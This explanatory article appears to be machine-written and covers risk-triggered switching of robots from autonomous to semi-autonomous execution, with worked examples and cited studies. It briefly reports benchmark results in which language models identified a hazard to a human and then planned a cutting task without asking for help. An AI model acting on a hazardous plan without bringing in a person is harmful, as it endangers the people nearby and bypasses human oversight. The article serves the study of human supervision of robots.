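# Switching a Robot from Autonomous to Semi-Autonomous Execution When Estimated Risk Crosses a Threshold

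## What it means to lower a robot's autonomy during a task

In risk-triggered autonomy switching, a robot carries out a task alone while its estimated risk stays low and brings in a person when the estimate crosses a set value. This is a form of variable autonomy. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues) describes variable-autonomy robots as having varying degrees of autonomous capability and being able to move between them. The aim is partly to save labour, because a person who has to watch one robot continuously can do little else. Some human help is still needed, since a robot without it stops at the first situation it can't handle. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of warehouse fleets and self-driving taxis, where a few people may have to supervise many machines and even fairly reliable control software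 will meet situations it can't handle.

In autonomous execution, the robot carries out the task on the assumption that no one needs to take part, though someone may be watching. In semi-autonomous execution, the robot does part of the work, and a person must choose, approve, correct or perform the rest. A downgrade is a switch from autonomous to semi-autonomous execution during operation.

### A downgrade at the seventh valve

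This invented example shows the sequence, and later sections use its numbers. A wheeled robot with one arm goes round a chemical plant closing valves from a list. Before the robot turns each valve, its software estimates the probability that the turn will fail. The plant's engineers have set the threshold at 5%. The estimates for the first six valves are between 1% and 3%, and the robot closes them without help. At the seventh, the handwheel is wet with condensation and a lamp throws glare across two of its spokes, so the estimate rises to 8%.

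Because 8% is above 5%, the robot does not start the turn. It draws its arm back from the pipework and stands still. An operator in the control room receives a request with the camera image, the planned grip and the direction of the turn. She sees that the grip would trap a finger of the gripper against a neighbouring pipe, so she moves the grip to the opposite side of the wheel and approves the turn. The robot carries it out while she watches. Her correction and approval were enough to make the turn semi-autonomous, even though she never steered the arm. The next valve is dry and well lit, and its score is 2%, so the robot goes back to working alone.

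### Levels of autonomy

An autonomy level is how much of a task the robot decides and does without a person. *Robotic intervention systems* (Mathieu and Wissmann, 2024; US patent 12,083,677) defines four such levels for jobs that include turning valves in industrial plants. The patent describes a design but reports no test of it, so it is useful here for its definitions and not as evidence.

| Mode | What the person does | What the machine does |
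|---|---|---|
| Full manual | Controls the robot's motion directly, decides timing and sequence, takes full responsibility for safety | Calculates the joint movements and displays data from the robot |
| Augmented control | Works through a simplified interface, may decide the timing but not the sequence, can make a safety judgement at any point | Shares in collision avoidance, motion compensation and the change from one task to the next |
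| Semi-autonomous | Chooses the task, starts it and monitors progress; can interrupt and step in with augmented control | Executes the task |
| Fully autonomous | Need not take part; may monitor and interrupt | Executes all tasks |

In the two lower rows, the arm's movements may be identical, but the rows differ in whether the job can go forward without a person. Semi-autonomous execution, in the sense given earlier, is broader than the patent's semi-autonomous mode because it also covers augmented control and tasks in which a person steers by hand for a stretch and the robot does the rest. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) applies the term to whole machines that can operate autonomously under some conditions but may require human intervention to achieve their goals. By that definition, the valve robot is semi-autonomous all day, including the hours when it works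 alone.

The patent also allows the robot's level of autonomy to change during a task. A "risk balancing module" monitors execution, and either the user or an unplanned safety situation that the robot cannot resolve itself can trigger the change. The system computes a "risk threshold" from the scene, the sub-tasks and one or more trust thresholds, and uses it to determine what share of the sub-tasks the user controls. The inventors intend that share to shrink over time. The patent's claims do not set a fixed risk value, such as 5%, above which the robot must call a person.

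The underlying idea is older. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) uses the term adjustable autonomy for entities that vary their own autonomy during operation and transfer decisions to others, typically human users, in key situations. It lists rules that earlier researchers had tried for transferring control: when the expected benefit of doing so exceeds that of acting alone, when uncertainty is high, when a wrong decision could cause significant harm, or when the machine lacks the ability to decide. An older patent, *Robotic intelligence kernel*, likewise describes a "dynamic autonomy structure" that adjusts the balance between operator intervention and robot initiative. The reference article *Autonomy* singles out Tom Sheridan's ten-step scale as the most widely cited scale for measuring the degree of autonomy. At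 step 1 the human does everything; at step 5 the computer executes an action if the human approves; at step 7 it acts and then informs the human; at step 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The valve robot went from about step 7 to step 5 and back, but only for the choice of grip and the decision to turn, while the machine kept fine control of the arm throughout. This supports Miller and Parasuraman's caution that such scales work best when applied to each sub-task separately.

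### The parts of an autonomy gate

An autonomy gate is the component that compares a risk score with a threshold and sets the autonomy level. To specify one, an engineer has to settle five things:

- the risk score, which is the number the gate reads;
- the threshold, which is the value of the risk score at which the gate switches;
- the switching rule, which turns one comparison or a run of them into a change of level;
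- the receiving mode, meaning the level to which the robot drops and the part the person then plays;
- the way back to autonomous execution.

The valve robot compares the estimated probability of a failed turn with a 5% threshold once before each turn. If the estimate is above the threshold, an operator has to approve the grip. The robot makes a new comparison at the next valve.

Hoque and colleagues published an algorithm, ThriftyDAgger, whose gate specifies each of these parts. The algorithm trains a robot to imitate a human supervisor, and the gate uses two scores, novelty and risk, to determine when the supervisor takes over. Novelty is the variance among the actions proposed by several versions of the control policy, each trained on a different sample of the supervisor's demonstrations. Wide disagreement suggests a state unlike those in the demonstrations. Risk is one minus a learned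 estimate of the probability that the robot will reach its goal from where it is, with later success counting for less. Each score has its own threshold, and the gate switches if either is exceeded. High novelty alone can trigger a switch because the risk estimate is reliable only near the states on which it was trained.

In ThriftyDAgger, the robot switches to full human control. It regains control only when both its proposed action is close to the supervisor's and its risk has fallen below a second threshold, lower than the one that triggered the switch. This use of two thresholds, called hysteresis, keeps a noisy risk score from repeatedly switching the mode back and forth. Hoque and colleagues adopted it to make interventions longer and interrupt the supervisor less often.

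*Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) describes a gate with three outcomes for robots that plan with a language model. The robot executes a request if the total risk is at most 0.30, asks for clarification if it is between 0.30 and 0.70, and rejects the request if it is higher. The gate first checks three components of the risk against separate limits, because low values in the other components could otherwise hide a high value in one. Only asking for clarification lowers the robot's autonomy, because a rejection doesn't hand any of the work to a person.

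A system can also recognise a hazard but have no rule for acting on it. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle hazards in robotic manipulation, includes a fruit-cutting task in which the models first predict the type of hazard. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 72B, both older models, predicted a hazard involving a human and then planned the cut without asking for help in all 100 of the responses counted. GPT-4o did so in 12 of 100.

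### Stops, blended control and switches that the operator chooses

Like an autonomy gate, an emergency stop begins when a reading passes a limit, but it gives no person a part in the task. *RoboAssist* (2026), a design for a humanoid that assists surgeons, has a supervisor program that watches for abnormal forces, excessive joint speed and persistent oscillation. When a detector trips, the program ends the current action, blocks further motion commands and keeps the robot stopped until someone issues an explicit recovery command. In *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026), the robot arm similarly moves to a safe pose when the score reaches the threshold, though that paper's evaluation used only simulated task descriptions.

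A downgrade may include a stop. The robot enters a hold state while it waits for a person; in the valve example, it stands still with its arm drawn back. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for such a safe waiting behaviour wherever the handover could take longer than the remaining safety margin allows. Zilberstein gives the example of the Mars rover Curiosity, which enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities. The rover keeps its battery charged and stays in contact with the control centre until engineers have assessed the situation and made a new plan.

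In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how robots respond to hazards, a robot should escalate to a human only when it cannot handle the situation safely itself. If a failure has done no irreversible harm and the robot has a workable alternative, it should recover by itself and verify the result before resuming the task.

Shared control is another arrangement, in which a person and a machine both act on the same movement and the autonomy level does not change. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, use the term only for mixing two inputs, as when software corrects an operator's steering to avoid a collision. The valve task would have involved shared control if the operator had pushed the gripper one way with a joystick while the software pushed it another, and the arm had followed a blend of the two.

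The operator may also decide when to switch. Chiou and colleagues call a system human-initiative if only the operator can change the level of autonomy, and mixed-initiative if the software can too. Hoque and colleagues argue that leaving the decision to the operator requires someone to watch the robot continuously to know when to step in. Letting both the operator and the software change the level can lead to conflict over control, as happened in an experiment Chiou and colleagues ran with a physical robot.

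Models of the operator's choice can also include a threshold, but on a different quantity. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) applies it to the person's propensity to override the machine. If switching carries the same penalty for the human and the machine, an override becomes worthwhile at a propensity of 0.5. The threshold is higher when taking over carries a much larger penalty for the human.

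### Risk, uncertainty and calibration

Risk combines the probability of a harmful outcome with its severity. When severity is expressed as a number, the two can be multiplied. In the invented valve example, a failed autonomous turn causes a loss of 100 units, so a score of 8% means an expected loss of 8 units. Semi-autonomous execution takes operator time valued at 4 units and still fails 1% of the time, with the same loss per failure. The 5% threshold follows from these figures.

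The valve gate can use probability alone because a failed turn would cause the same loss at every valve on the list. If one of the valves were on a rainwater drain, where a failed turn caused a loss of only 5 units, a score of 8% would mean an expected loss of 0.4 units, but the gate would still call the operator.

Published risk scores often leave out severity. As *Physical AI* points out, ThriftyDAgger's score concerns task success rather than physical harm, so human takeover complements physical safety mechanisms but cannot replace them. A robot can complete a task without doing so safely. On two hazardous tasks near people in *ResponsibleRobotBench*, with no human help available, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each completed the task in 94% of runs and Qwen 72B in 87%, but none of them completed it safely in any run. A perfectly accurate estimate of task failure would have been 6% for the two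 GPT models and 13% for Qwen.

Uncertainty describes how widely the predictions of the robot's model spread, or how unfamiliar its input is. It can be high when an error would do no harm and low when an error would be grave. Hoque and colleagues give examples of both. While a gripper moves through free space, the robot's proposed action may differ widely from the supervisor's without consequence. Bringing an eating utensil close to a person's mouth may be entirely familiar to the robot and still leave little room for error. In the plant, a handwheel in a new colour of paint might raise the model's uncertainty even though it is as easy to turn as before, while a steam valve with the wrong tag might not raise it at all. If uncertainty alone triggered the switch to semi-autonomous execution, the operator would be called to the painted wheel and the robot would turn the mislabelled valve on its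 own.

Even a score for the right quantity needs to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. About 5% of the valve turns scored 5% should fail. One failure at that score doesn't show that the score is wrong, so checking calibration takes many turns. Scores can also rank valves correctly without being calibrated. If the software doubled every score, the valves would stay in the same order from safest to most dangerous, but a routine valve at 3% would be scored 6%, and the software would call the operator.

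A failure predictor can lose its calibration when a robot moves from simulation to hardware. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes a robot that steers a guidewire through blood vessels, with failure predictors that trigger a warning when the predicted risk reaches 50%. In simulation, the predictors caught 99.3% to 100% of failures, with a median warning time of roughly 20 to 27 control steps. On a physical test bed, the predicted risk still rose before failures, so the predictions remained partly informative. But it also rose during successful runs, often above 50%.

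Some successes above that line are expected, since about half of the runs that a calibrated score puts at 50% should succeed. The paper still treats the warnings as a defect. It suggests that device motion, timing or image coordinates differed between the two settings, and calls for calibration on physical equipment before anyone relies on the output. A predictor that warns during successful navigation could add to the operator's work or lead to the withdrawal of a wire that was on course.

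## How the robot estimates the risk of carrying on alone

The 8% that stopped the valve robot at the seventh valve was an estimate, which engineers can produce in several ways. Some scores measure a physical hazard, such as the gap between the arm and a pipe. Others measure how far the task has fallen behind, how uncertain the robot's control model is, or how much the scene differs from the model's training data. Engineers can also train a separate model on past successes and failures to predict new failures. These scores come in seconds, bits, distances and arbitrary units, and most need further work before a gate can compare them with a threshold such as 5%.

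### Physical hazards

Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the robot is approaching it:

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

In the invented plant, a gripper 30 cm from a pipe and approaching it at 15 cm per second has a time to collision of two seconds. If the depth camera has overstated the distance by 10 cm, the true time is 1.3 seconds. Time to collision also does not reflect the risk when the arm moves along a pipe at a steady gap of 1 cm. The closing speed is then zero and the time to collision infinite, although a small jolt would cause contact.

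A clearance score covers that case. Long, Long and colleagues (2018), who designed hazard scores for humanoid robots that would dismantle nuclear facilities, use the formula

collision risk = (1 − d/D)ᵇ

where d is the smallest gap between the robot and its surroundings, D is a safety margin and b is a constant. With a margin of 20 cm and b set to 2, a gap of 15 cm scores 0.06 and a gap of 5 cm scores 0.56. The score for a whole movement combines the closest approach with the time the robot spends near obstacles.

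A standing robot keeps its balance while the point directly below its centre of mass lies within the area its feet enclose, so their toppling score depends on the distance from that point to the area's edge. If the point seems to be 2 cm inside the edge but the estimate may be off by 3 cm, the robot may already be losing its balance. The grasp score rises along an S-shaped curve as the hand's starting position and angle move away from the ideal. In 34 simulations, Long and colleagues closed a hand on an object, shook the object hard and measured the grip again. Grip quality varied smoothly with the hand's starting position, which supports the score. But friction and the object's weight also affect whether a grip holds, and the robot often can't know them in advance.

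They then simulated Valkyrie, NASA's humanoid, moving a book with only its left hand, with only its right hand, and by passing the book from one hand to the other, with ten runs of each method. Passing the book had the lowest scores for collision and falling, and it never failed. The left-hand method had a higher fall score than the right-hand method (7.9 against 7.0), yet the robot fell in two of the left-handed runs and three of the right-handed ones, a difference that may be chance. The safest method could be identified from the scores, but a fall score of 7.9 does not correspond to any particular probability of falling.

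Closeness to obstacles is also an imperfect sign of danger. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) compared a fixed clearance margin with a learned one in simulated navigation. The learned margin was wider at doorways and corners and narrower in open areas. With it, the robot spent more of its path within 20 cm of an obstacle (2.9%, against 1.8% with the fixed margin) but succeeded more often (91.5% of trials, against 87.8%).

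Designers can also add several readings into one risk score. *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats* (Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017) describes a simulated delivery rover whose threat score had four equally weighted terms: an attacking drone's distance, sound and speed, and the rover's own battery level. The rover fled or sought refuge when the total reached set thresholds. The software calculated the sound and speed from the distance, so a faulty distance reading would have distorted three of the four terms.

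### Lack of progress

A robot can be failing at its task even when it is in no danger of a collision. A progress score compares what the robot has achieved with what it should have achieved by now. If the handwheel in the invented example should have turned 90 degrees after ten seconds but has turned only 30, the shortfall is 60 degrees, or two thirds of the expected movement. Chiou and colleagues used a progress score based on motion error for a mobile robot.

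A simpler version needs no expected schedule. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) counted the control intervals since a robot's gripper last moved more than 1 cm from one interval to the next. One of their two control models used eight-step intervals, so a count of five meant the gripper had barely moved for 40 of the 220 steps allowed for the task.

This count detects a stalled arm, but it stays at zero while a gripper moves steadily towards the wrong object. Such mistakes can be common. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an AI model classified 1,258 failures from videos of simulated manipulation tasks. The robot acted on the wrong object in 37% of them and got stuck or stopped making progress in 14%.

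### The model's own uncertainty

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Some of these models assign a probability to each possible movement before choosing one. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of movement i. Suppose the valve robot has four possible grips. If its model gives one grip a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. If it gives each grip 25%, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four options. Entropy is low even when the model gives a high probability to the wrong grip, so it misses those errors. It can also cause false alarms. If two grips would work equally well and the model gives each 50%, the entropy is 1 bit even though the robot could use either.

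ThriftyDAgger's novelty score measures disagreement within an ensemble, a set of models trained separately for the same task. The formula is

variance = (1/K) Σ (aₖ − ā)²

Here K is the number of models, aₖ is the action output by model k, and ā is the average action. If five models output wrist turns of 29, 30, 30, 30 and 31 degrees, the variance is 0.4. If they output 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 degrees, the variance is 200, although the average is still 30. The score can be low even when the action is wrong, because models trained on similar demonstrations can all make the same mistake.

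Running several large models takes a lot of computation, so some monitors draw repeated samples from one model instead. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues took eight samples per interval and measured their spread. Comparing successive plans also takes less computation. A model may plan a short series of movements and then plan again before finishing it, so the two plans overlap. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) scores the disagreement between the overlapping parts, adjusted for speed, and treats persistent inconsistency as a sign of likely failure.

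How well these scores work depends heavily on the control model. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) tested several of them on two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. AUC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Score | OpenVLA-OFT, simulation | π0, simulation | π0, real arm |
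|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability of the chosen movement | 0.832 | 0.494 | 0.661 |
| Entropy | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.705 |
| Abrupt changes in acceleration | 0.509 | 0.884 | 0.742 |
| Predicted deviation from an expert's action | not tested | 0.884 | 0.759 |
| Distance from familiar internal states | 0.863 | 0.922 | 0.912 |

The probability of the chosen movement worked well for OpenVLA-OFT but was no better than guessing for π0 in simulation. Abrupt changes in acceleration showed the reverse pattern. The results in the first column are the least certain because only 26 of its 600 runs failed, compared with 259 of 600 in the second and 120 of 240 in the third. Disagreement among actions sampled from π0 was also unreliable, with an AUC of 0.70 on one group of simulated tasks but 0.62, 0.52 and 0.51 on three others.

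### Distance from familiar data

The score in the table's last row compares the robot's present situation with situations in which things went well. Lyu and colleagues recorded the control model's internal state, a list of numbers that the network computes on the way to an action, during demonstrations and successful runs. For each new state they then calculated the Mahalanobis distance from that collection:

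D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

In this formula, z is the new state, μ is the average of the recorded states, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each feature's difference from its average by that feature's standard deviation, then takes the square root of the sum of the squares. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a state 3 above average on the first and 10 above average on the second is at a distance of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2.

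SentryVLA pauses the robot when the distance exceeds 8.16. This rule flagged 156 of the 259 failures (60%) and 3 of the 341 successes (0.9%) in the 600 simulated π0 runs. All 65 cases of an unsafe state were in runs that it flagged. A test on the real arm covered one type of failure, which the researchers provoked by putting the target out of reach so that the arm would move towards its joint limits. The arm's built-in protection had to stop it in all 20 trials without the monitor, but in only 4 of 20 with it, because the monitor had paused the arm first in the other 16.

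The detector's performance also varied widely between groups of simulated tasks. On tasks not used to fit it, the AUC was 0.97 for the group that includes the 600 runs above, but 0.71, 0.60 and 0.58 for three other groups. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a distance score can miss failures that occur close to familiar states. The score can also rise when the robot encounters something new but harmless, such as a repainted handwheel.

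### Learned failure predictors

A learned predictor estimates risk after training on recorded failures. *SAFE* (2025) trains one on both successful and failed runs. The predictor uses a vision-language-action model's internal features to calculate a single number for how likely the task is to fail. *SAFE* also evaluates the predictor on tasks outside the training set.

*SAFE* labels every moment of a failed run as a failure. Podolinsky and colleagues argue that a predictor trained on moments after the failure learns to recognize runs that have already failed rather than runs that are about to fail. Their predictor, VLA-TuG, so uses only the part of a failed run up to the mistake. At each step, a small network with a memory of earlier steps reads the control model's internal state and gives a score between 0 and 1.

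A detection counted only if the alarm came no later than the failure. The score is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect detector would score 100, and one that raised alarms at random at the start of runs would score about 20. In simulation, VLA-TuG scored 67 to 75 on tasks from its training set and 39 to 48 on new tasks. On 399 runs of a real arm, 254 of which failed, VLA-TuG scored 47.6 on familiar tasks and a version of SAFE scored 44.5. On new tasks they scored 25.8 and 25.1, not much better than chance.

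Warning time can be short even when detection works. Failed grasps made up 57% of the failures on the real arm and occurred on average 4.7 seconds into a run, so even an alarm at the start would have given less than five seconds' warning on average. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) measures warning time as a fraction of the run's length. In its simulated tests, its own detector raised alarms slightly before the failure on average. A version of SAFE raised them after the failure on average in three of four settings, in one of them by 27% of the run, or more than five seconds in a 20-second run. These averages leave out failures that the detector missed.

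*FailureSpot* (2026) reduces labelling work by using moment-by-moment labels for only 15% of the training data. Its alarms also came before the average time of failure, but that may still be too late for many individual runs. Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt this detector from its published description, and it scored only 20 to 45 on their measure on new simulated tasks, though the original might have done better. Studies agree more about which inputs a predictor should use. In a comparison on 600 runs, *Progress Probes P²* (2026) also found that monitors using the control model's internal features performed best.

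The meaning of an alarm depends on how often the robot fails. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an alarm is correct:

P(failure given an alarm) = pT ÷ (pT + (1 − p)F)

p is the share of runs that fail, T is the share of failures detected, and F is the share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm. In SentryVLA's 600 simulated runs, 43% failed, and 156 of the 159 alarms (98%) were correct. If the invented valve robot had a detector with the same T and F but failed in only 2% of turns, 58% of its alarms would be correct.

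Acting on an alarm isn't always worthwhile, even when the alarm is correct. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the effect of stopping a simulated robot and restarting its task after each alarm. Even a detector that caught every failure immediately could raise false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before unnecessary restarts lost more than early stops saved. Asking a person for help has different drawbacks, so the limit for a downgrade may differ.

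### Ranking and calibration

AUC measures only ranking. To measure calibration, researchers often use the expected calibration error. They group runs by score, find the gap between the average score and the actual failure rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Suppose the invented valve robot makes 100 turns. It estimates a 2% risk of failure for 80 of them, and four of those (5%) fail. It estimates a 10% risk for the other 20, and six of those (30%) fail. The ranking is right, because the group with the higher estimate fails more often, but the calibration error is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 6.4 percentage points. If the robot had estimated 10% for every turn, the calibration error would have been zero, since ten of the 100 turns failed, but the estimates would have been useless for deciding which turns needed an operator.

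The training method can distort the risk scores. VLA-TuG's training balances the weight of successes and failures, and its designers note that the score need not be a probability. If the valve robot's designers balanced their data this way and only 2% of turns failed, a turn with the average 2% risk of failure would score 50%.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied four models in simulation. They used the average probability of the chosen movements as the model's confidence that the task would succeed. The calibration of this confidence improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or worsened. One reason is that a model can assign a high probability to its next movement even after an earlier mistake has made success impossible. Averaging the confidence over all steps so far separated successes from failures better,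 but the confidence remained far too high. Near the end of the runs, even the group with the lowest confidence had high confidence, although almost none of its runs succeeded.

Designers can correct such scores with Platt scaling, which passes each one through an S-shaped curve fitted to the outcomes of trial runs. As long as the curve rises, the cases stay in the same order, so Platt scaling can fix poor calibration but not poor ranking.

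*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) retrained a control model to help its action probabilities distinguish successful runs from failed ones. In simulation, the retrained model's AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.61 to 0.64 for predictors attached to the original model, though the advantage over one of these predictors was statistically inconclusive. Task success fell from 58% to 55%, and Godwin does not claim that the method makes robots safer.

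A score may also be well calibrated for a quantity other than failure. SentryVLA predicts an upper limit on how far an action will deviate from an expert's. The limit is designed to hold 90% of the time, and it held 90.0% of the time on held-out demonstrations. But a robot can deviate from the expert's action and still succeed, so the limit isn't a probability of failure.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for software agents based on language models, calibration at each step doesn't guarantee calibration over a whole task. The same arithmetic applies to the valve robot. Suppose it correctly estimates a 2% chance of failure for each of seven turns. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 13%. If all seven turns fail together or not at all, perhaps because of a loose gripper, the chance is 2%.

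Calibration is harder on new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues compared methods of setting a threshold to keep the false alarm rate below a target, repeating the experiment 14 times. On new tasks, existing methods kept the rate below the target in at most 21% of repetitions. The researchers' own method set no threshold in four to seven of the 14 repetitions, depending on the target, because the data were not sufficient to support one. In the remaining repetitions, it kept the rate below the target 40% to 86% of the time.

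### Adding severity

When a turn could go wrong in several ways, the risk is the sum of the expected losses:

risk = Σ (probability of outcome × loss from outcome)

Suppose turning another valve in the invented plant carries a 6% chance of slipping, with a loss of 10 units, and a 1% chance of snapping the valve stem, with a loss of 400. The risk is 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 units, and most of it comes from the less likely outcome.

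A score that measures only uncertainty, such as entropy, can't go directly into this formula because it isn't a probability of failure and doesn't reflect how bad a failure would be. The plant's engineers would first need trial runs to find out how often valve turns fail at a given entropy. Suppose 4% fail at 1 bit. The expected loss is then 0.2 units at the rainwater valve, where a failure means a loss of 5 units; 4 units at an ordinary valve, where the loss is 100; and 20 units at a steam valve where the loss is 500. A gate based on entropy alone would treat all three valves alike.

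Severity is also difficult to estimate. Long and colleagues gave toppling more weight than collision, which they acknowledged was a simplification. They noted that the severity of a collision should increase with speed and be higher for sensitive parts such as cameras. They considered it unreasonable, and perhaps unethical, to expect a robot in an unknown nuclear environment to rate the severity of everything that could go wrong. They proposed that the robot report the likelihood to an operator with experience of hazardous material.

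Predicting the type of failure could help estimate severity, because designers could assign a different loss to each type. VLA-TuG predicts one of ten types, including failed grasps and dropped objects. Compared with always naming the most common type, it was up to 79% more accurate on new simulated tasks but only 8% more accurate on new tasks with the real arm.

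## The switching rule, from noisy score to change of mode and back

The simplest switching rule is to downgrade if the score exceeds the threshold. It suits a robot that makes one comparison per task, as the valve robot does before each turn. But many robots make several comparisons a second, and noise can push the score over the threshold in any of them.

Suppose the invented valve robot also checks its score ten times a second during a turn, and a turn takes ten seconds. Nothing is wrong with the valve, but each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the turn is

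1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If each of the 100 checks in a turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the robot would call the operator needlessly on nearly two thirds of the turns that are going well. To cut this to 1%, the plant's engineers would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per check, and a threshold high enough to achieve that would miss more real failures. But successive checks are rarely independent, because the same glare is still on the same spoke a tenth of a second later. If all 100 checks shared a single error, the robot would call needlessly on only 1% of those turns. A real robot's rate will usually fall between 1% and two thirds.

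The one-line rule also lacks a condition for returning to autonomous mode. If the robot resumes as soon as the score drops below the threshold, a single noisy reading makes it stop the arm, call the operator and cancel the call a tenth of a second later.

### A switcher fitted to operators' past decisions

Chiou and colleagues ran into excessive switching with a wheeled robot that an operator drives from a distance. Their software could switch the robot between autonomous navigation and teleoperation, in which the operator steers with a joypad. Its score was a motion error:

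motion error = planner's speed − robot's speed

The planner's speed comes from a route planner that uses a map and ignores unmapped obstacles, so it represents how fast the robot would move towards its goal if nothing got in the way. A robot that brakes for a moment has a brief error that doesn't matter. The software therefore smooths the error with an exponential moving average:

Eₜ = α eₜ + (1 − α) Eₜ₋₁

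Here eₜ is the newest error, Eₜ is the smoothed error, and α is the weight of the newest observation.

The researchers chose α and the threshold by grid search, trying many combinations of the two values. They used recordings from an earlier experiment in which only the operators could switch modes. For each combination, they replayed the robot's recorded motion through the switcher and compared its switches with the operators'. The penalty for a combination grew with the time difference between the two sets of switches, and each software switch more than five seconds from any operator switch added to it. The combination with the lowest total penalty was α = 0.06 and a threshold of 0.07 m/s.

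At that setting, smoothing reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to √(α/(2 − α)), or 18%, of its original size, but it also slows the response. If a robot that was keeping pace suddenly stalls, its error jumps to 0.1 m/s, the largest value in the design. The average then takes 20 observations to pass 0.07 m/s, which would be two seconds at ten observations a second.

Despite the smoothing and fitting, the switcher failed in a small pilot. Chiou and colleagues judged it intrusive and impractical because it switched so often, which they blamed on its oversensitivity to drops in performance. The fitting method may have contributed. A replay can't show how the robot would have moved after a switch that never took place, so the search couldn't detect one switch leading to another. The same researchers had also found earlier that operators sometimes switch out of preference or because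 they foresee trouble, and those switches are poor evidence of how large an error people will tolerate.

### Fuzzy rules and a struggle for control

The replacement uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to more than one category. For example, a smoothed error of 0.07 m/s is "medium" to a degree of 0.67 and "large" to a degree of 0.25. The software switches modes when the error is large, unless the robot is reversing, on the assumption that whoever is driving is then backing out of trouble. After each switch, the software restarts the average and can't switch again for a couple of seconds.

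With the published settings, "large" overtakes "medium" at about 0.074 m/s. So when the robot moves forwards, the fuzzy rule acts much like a plain threshold slightly above the old one, and much of any improvement may have come from the exception for reversing.

The rule switches control between the operator and autonomous navigation when the one in control is underperforming. If the robot stalls while navigating alone, the operator gets control, and if it stalls while the operator is steering, autonomous navigation takes over. The same evidence can therefore raise or lower the robot's autonomy.

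Chiou and colleagues tested it in two experiments. In the first, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an 11 by 13.5 metre maze and back. In one stretch, the researchers added noise to the laser scanner to impair autonomous navigation. In another, they distracted the operator with cards showing pairs of three-dimensional shapes to compare. Each person made one run in which both the operator and the software could switch modes, and one in which only the software could. The researchers compared these with runs the same people had made seven months earlier, when only the operator could switch.

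The second experiment used a physical robot in a corridor and offices at the University of Birmingham. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, searched for hazard signs and for soft toys that stood in for disaster victims, then marked them on a floor plan. An unmapped box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces disturbed the laser, and the Wi-Fi was weak in one office. Each person made three runs, and the order of the three control modes varied between people.

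| Who could switch | Simulation: time | Workload | Switches | Physical robot: time | Workload | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 10.4 | 327.9 s | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Operator and software | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 13.6 | 349.5 s | 29.9 | 15.1 |
| Software only | 392.3 s | 28.9 | 3.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Nobody (teleoperation throughout) | not tested | not tested | not tested | 366.3 s | 38.9 | none |

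The workload figures come from a standard questionnaire on which higher scores mean a harder task. In simulation, people finished fastest when both the operator and the software could switch modes, and the time differences were statistically significant. But the operator-only runs all came first, so practice may explain part of the gain. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in the shared mode.

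The advantage disappeared with the physical robot. Operators who controlled the switching themselves were significantly faster than those who steered throughout, but the shared mode did not differ significantly from either. The software now made 3.4 of the 15.1 switches, and some of these led to a conflict over control. When operators drove closer to a sign to read it, or moved the robot slowly through the gap beside the box, they departed from the planner's route, so the error rose and the software switched to autonomous navigation. The operators had not finished what they were doing, so they switched back.

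Some participants said the software was intrusive at times and kept them from driving freely. The pause of a couple of seconds after each switch didn't prevent the conflict, which Chiou and colleagues think happens over a longer period. Runs with more software switches also took longer (correlation 0.68). The conflict may have slowed people down, or people who were already slow may have triggered more switches.

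### Filters and two thresholds

A simpler filter than the moving average requires several high scores in a row. With a 1% false-alarm rate and independent checks, three in a row would occur by chance in about 0.01% of 100-check turns. The rule also delays a genuine downgrade by at least two checks. If a real fault pushes only 80% of scores above the threshold, the robot needs nearly five checks on average to get three high scores in a row.

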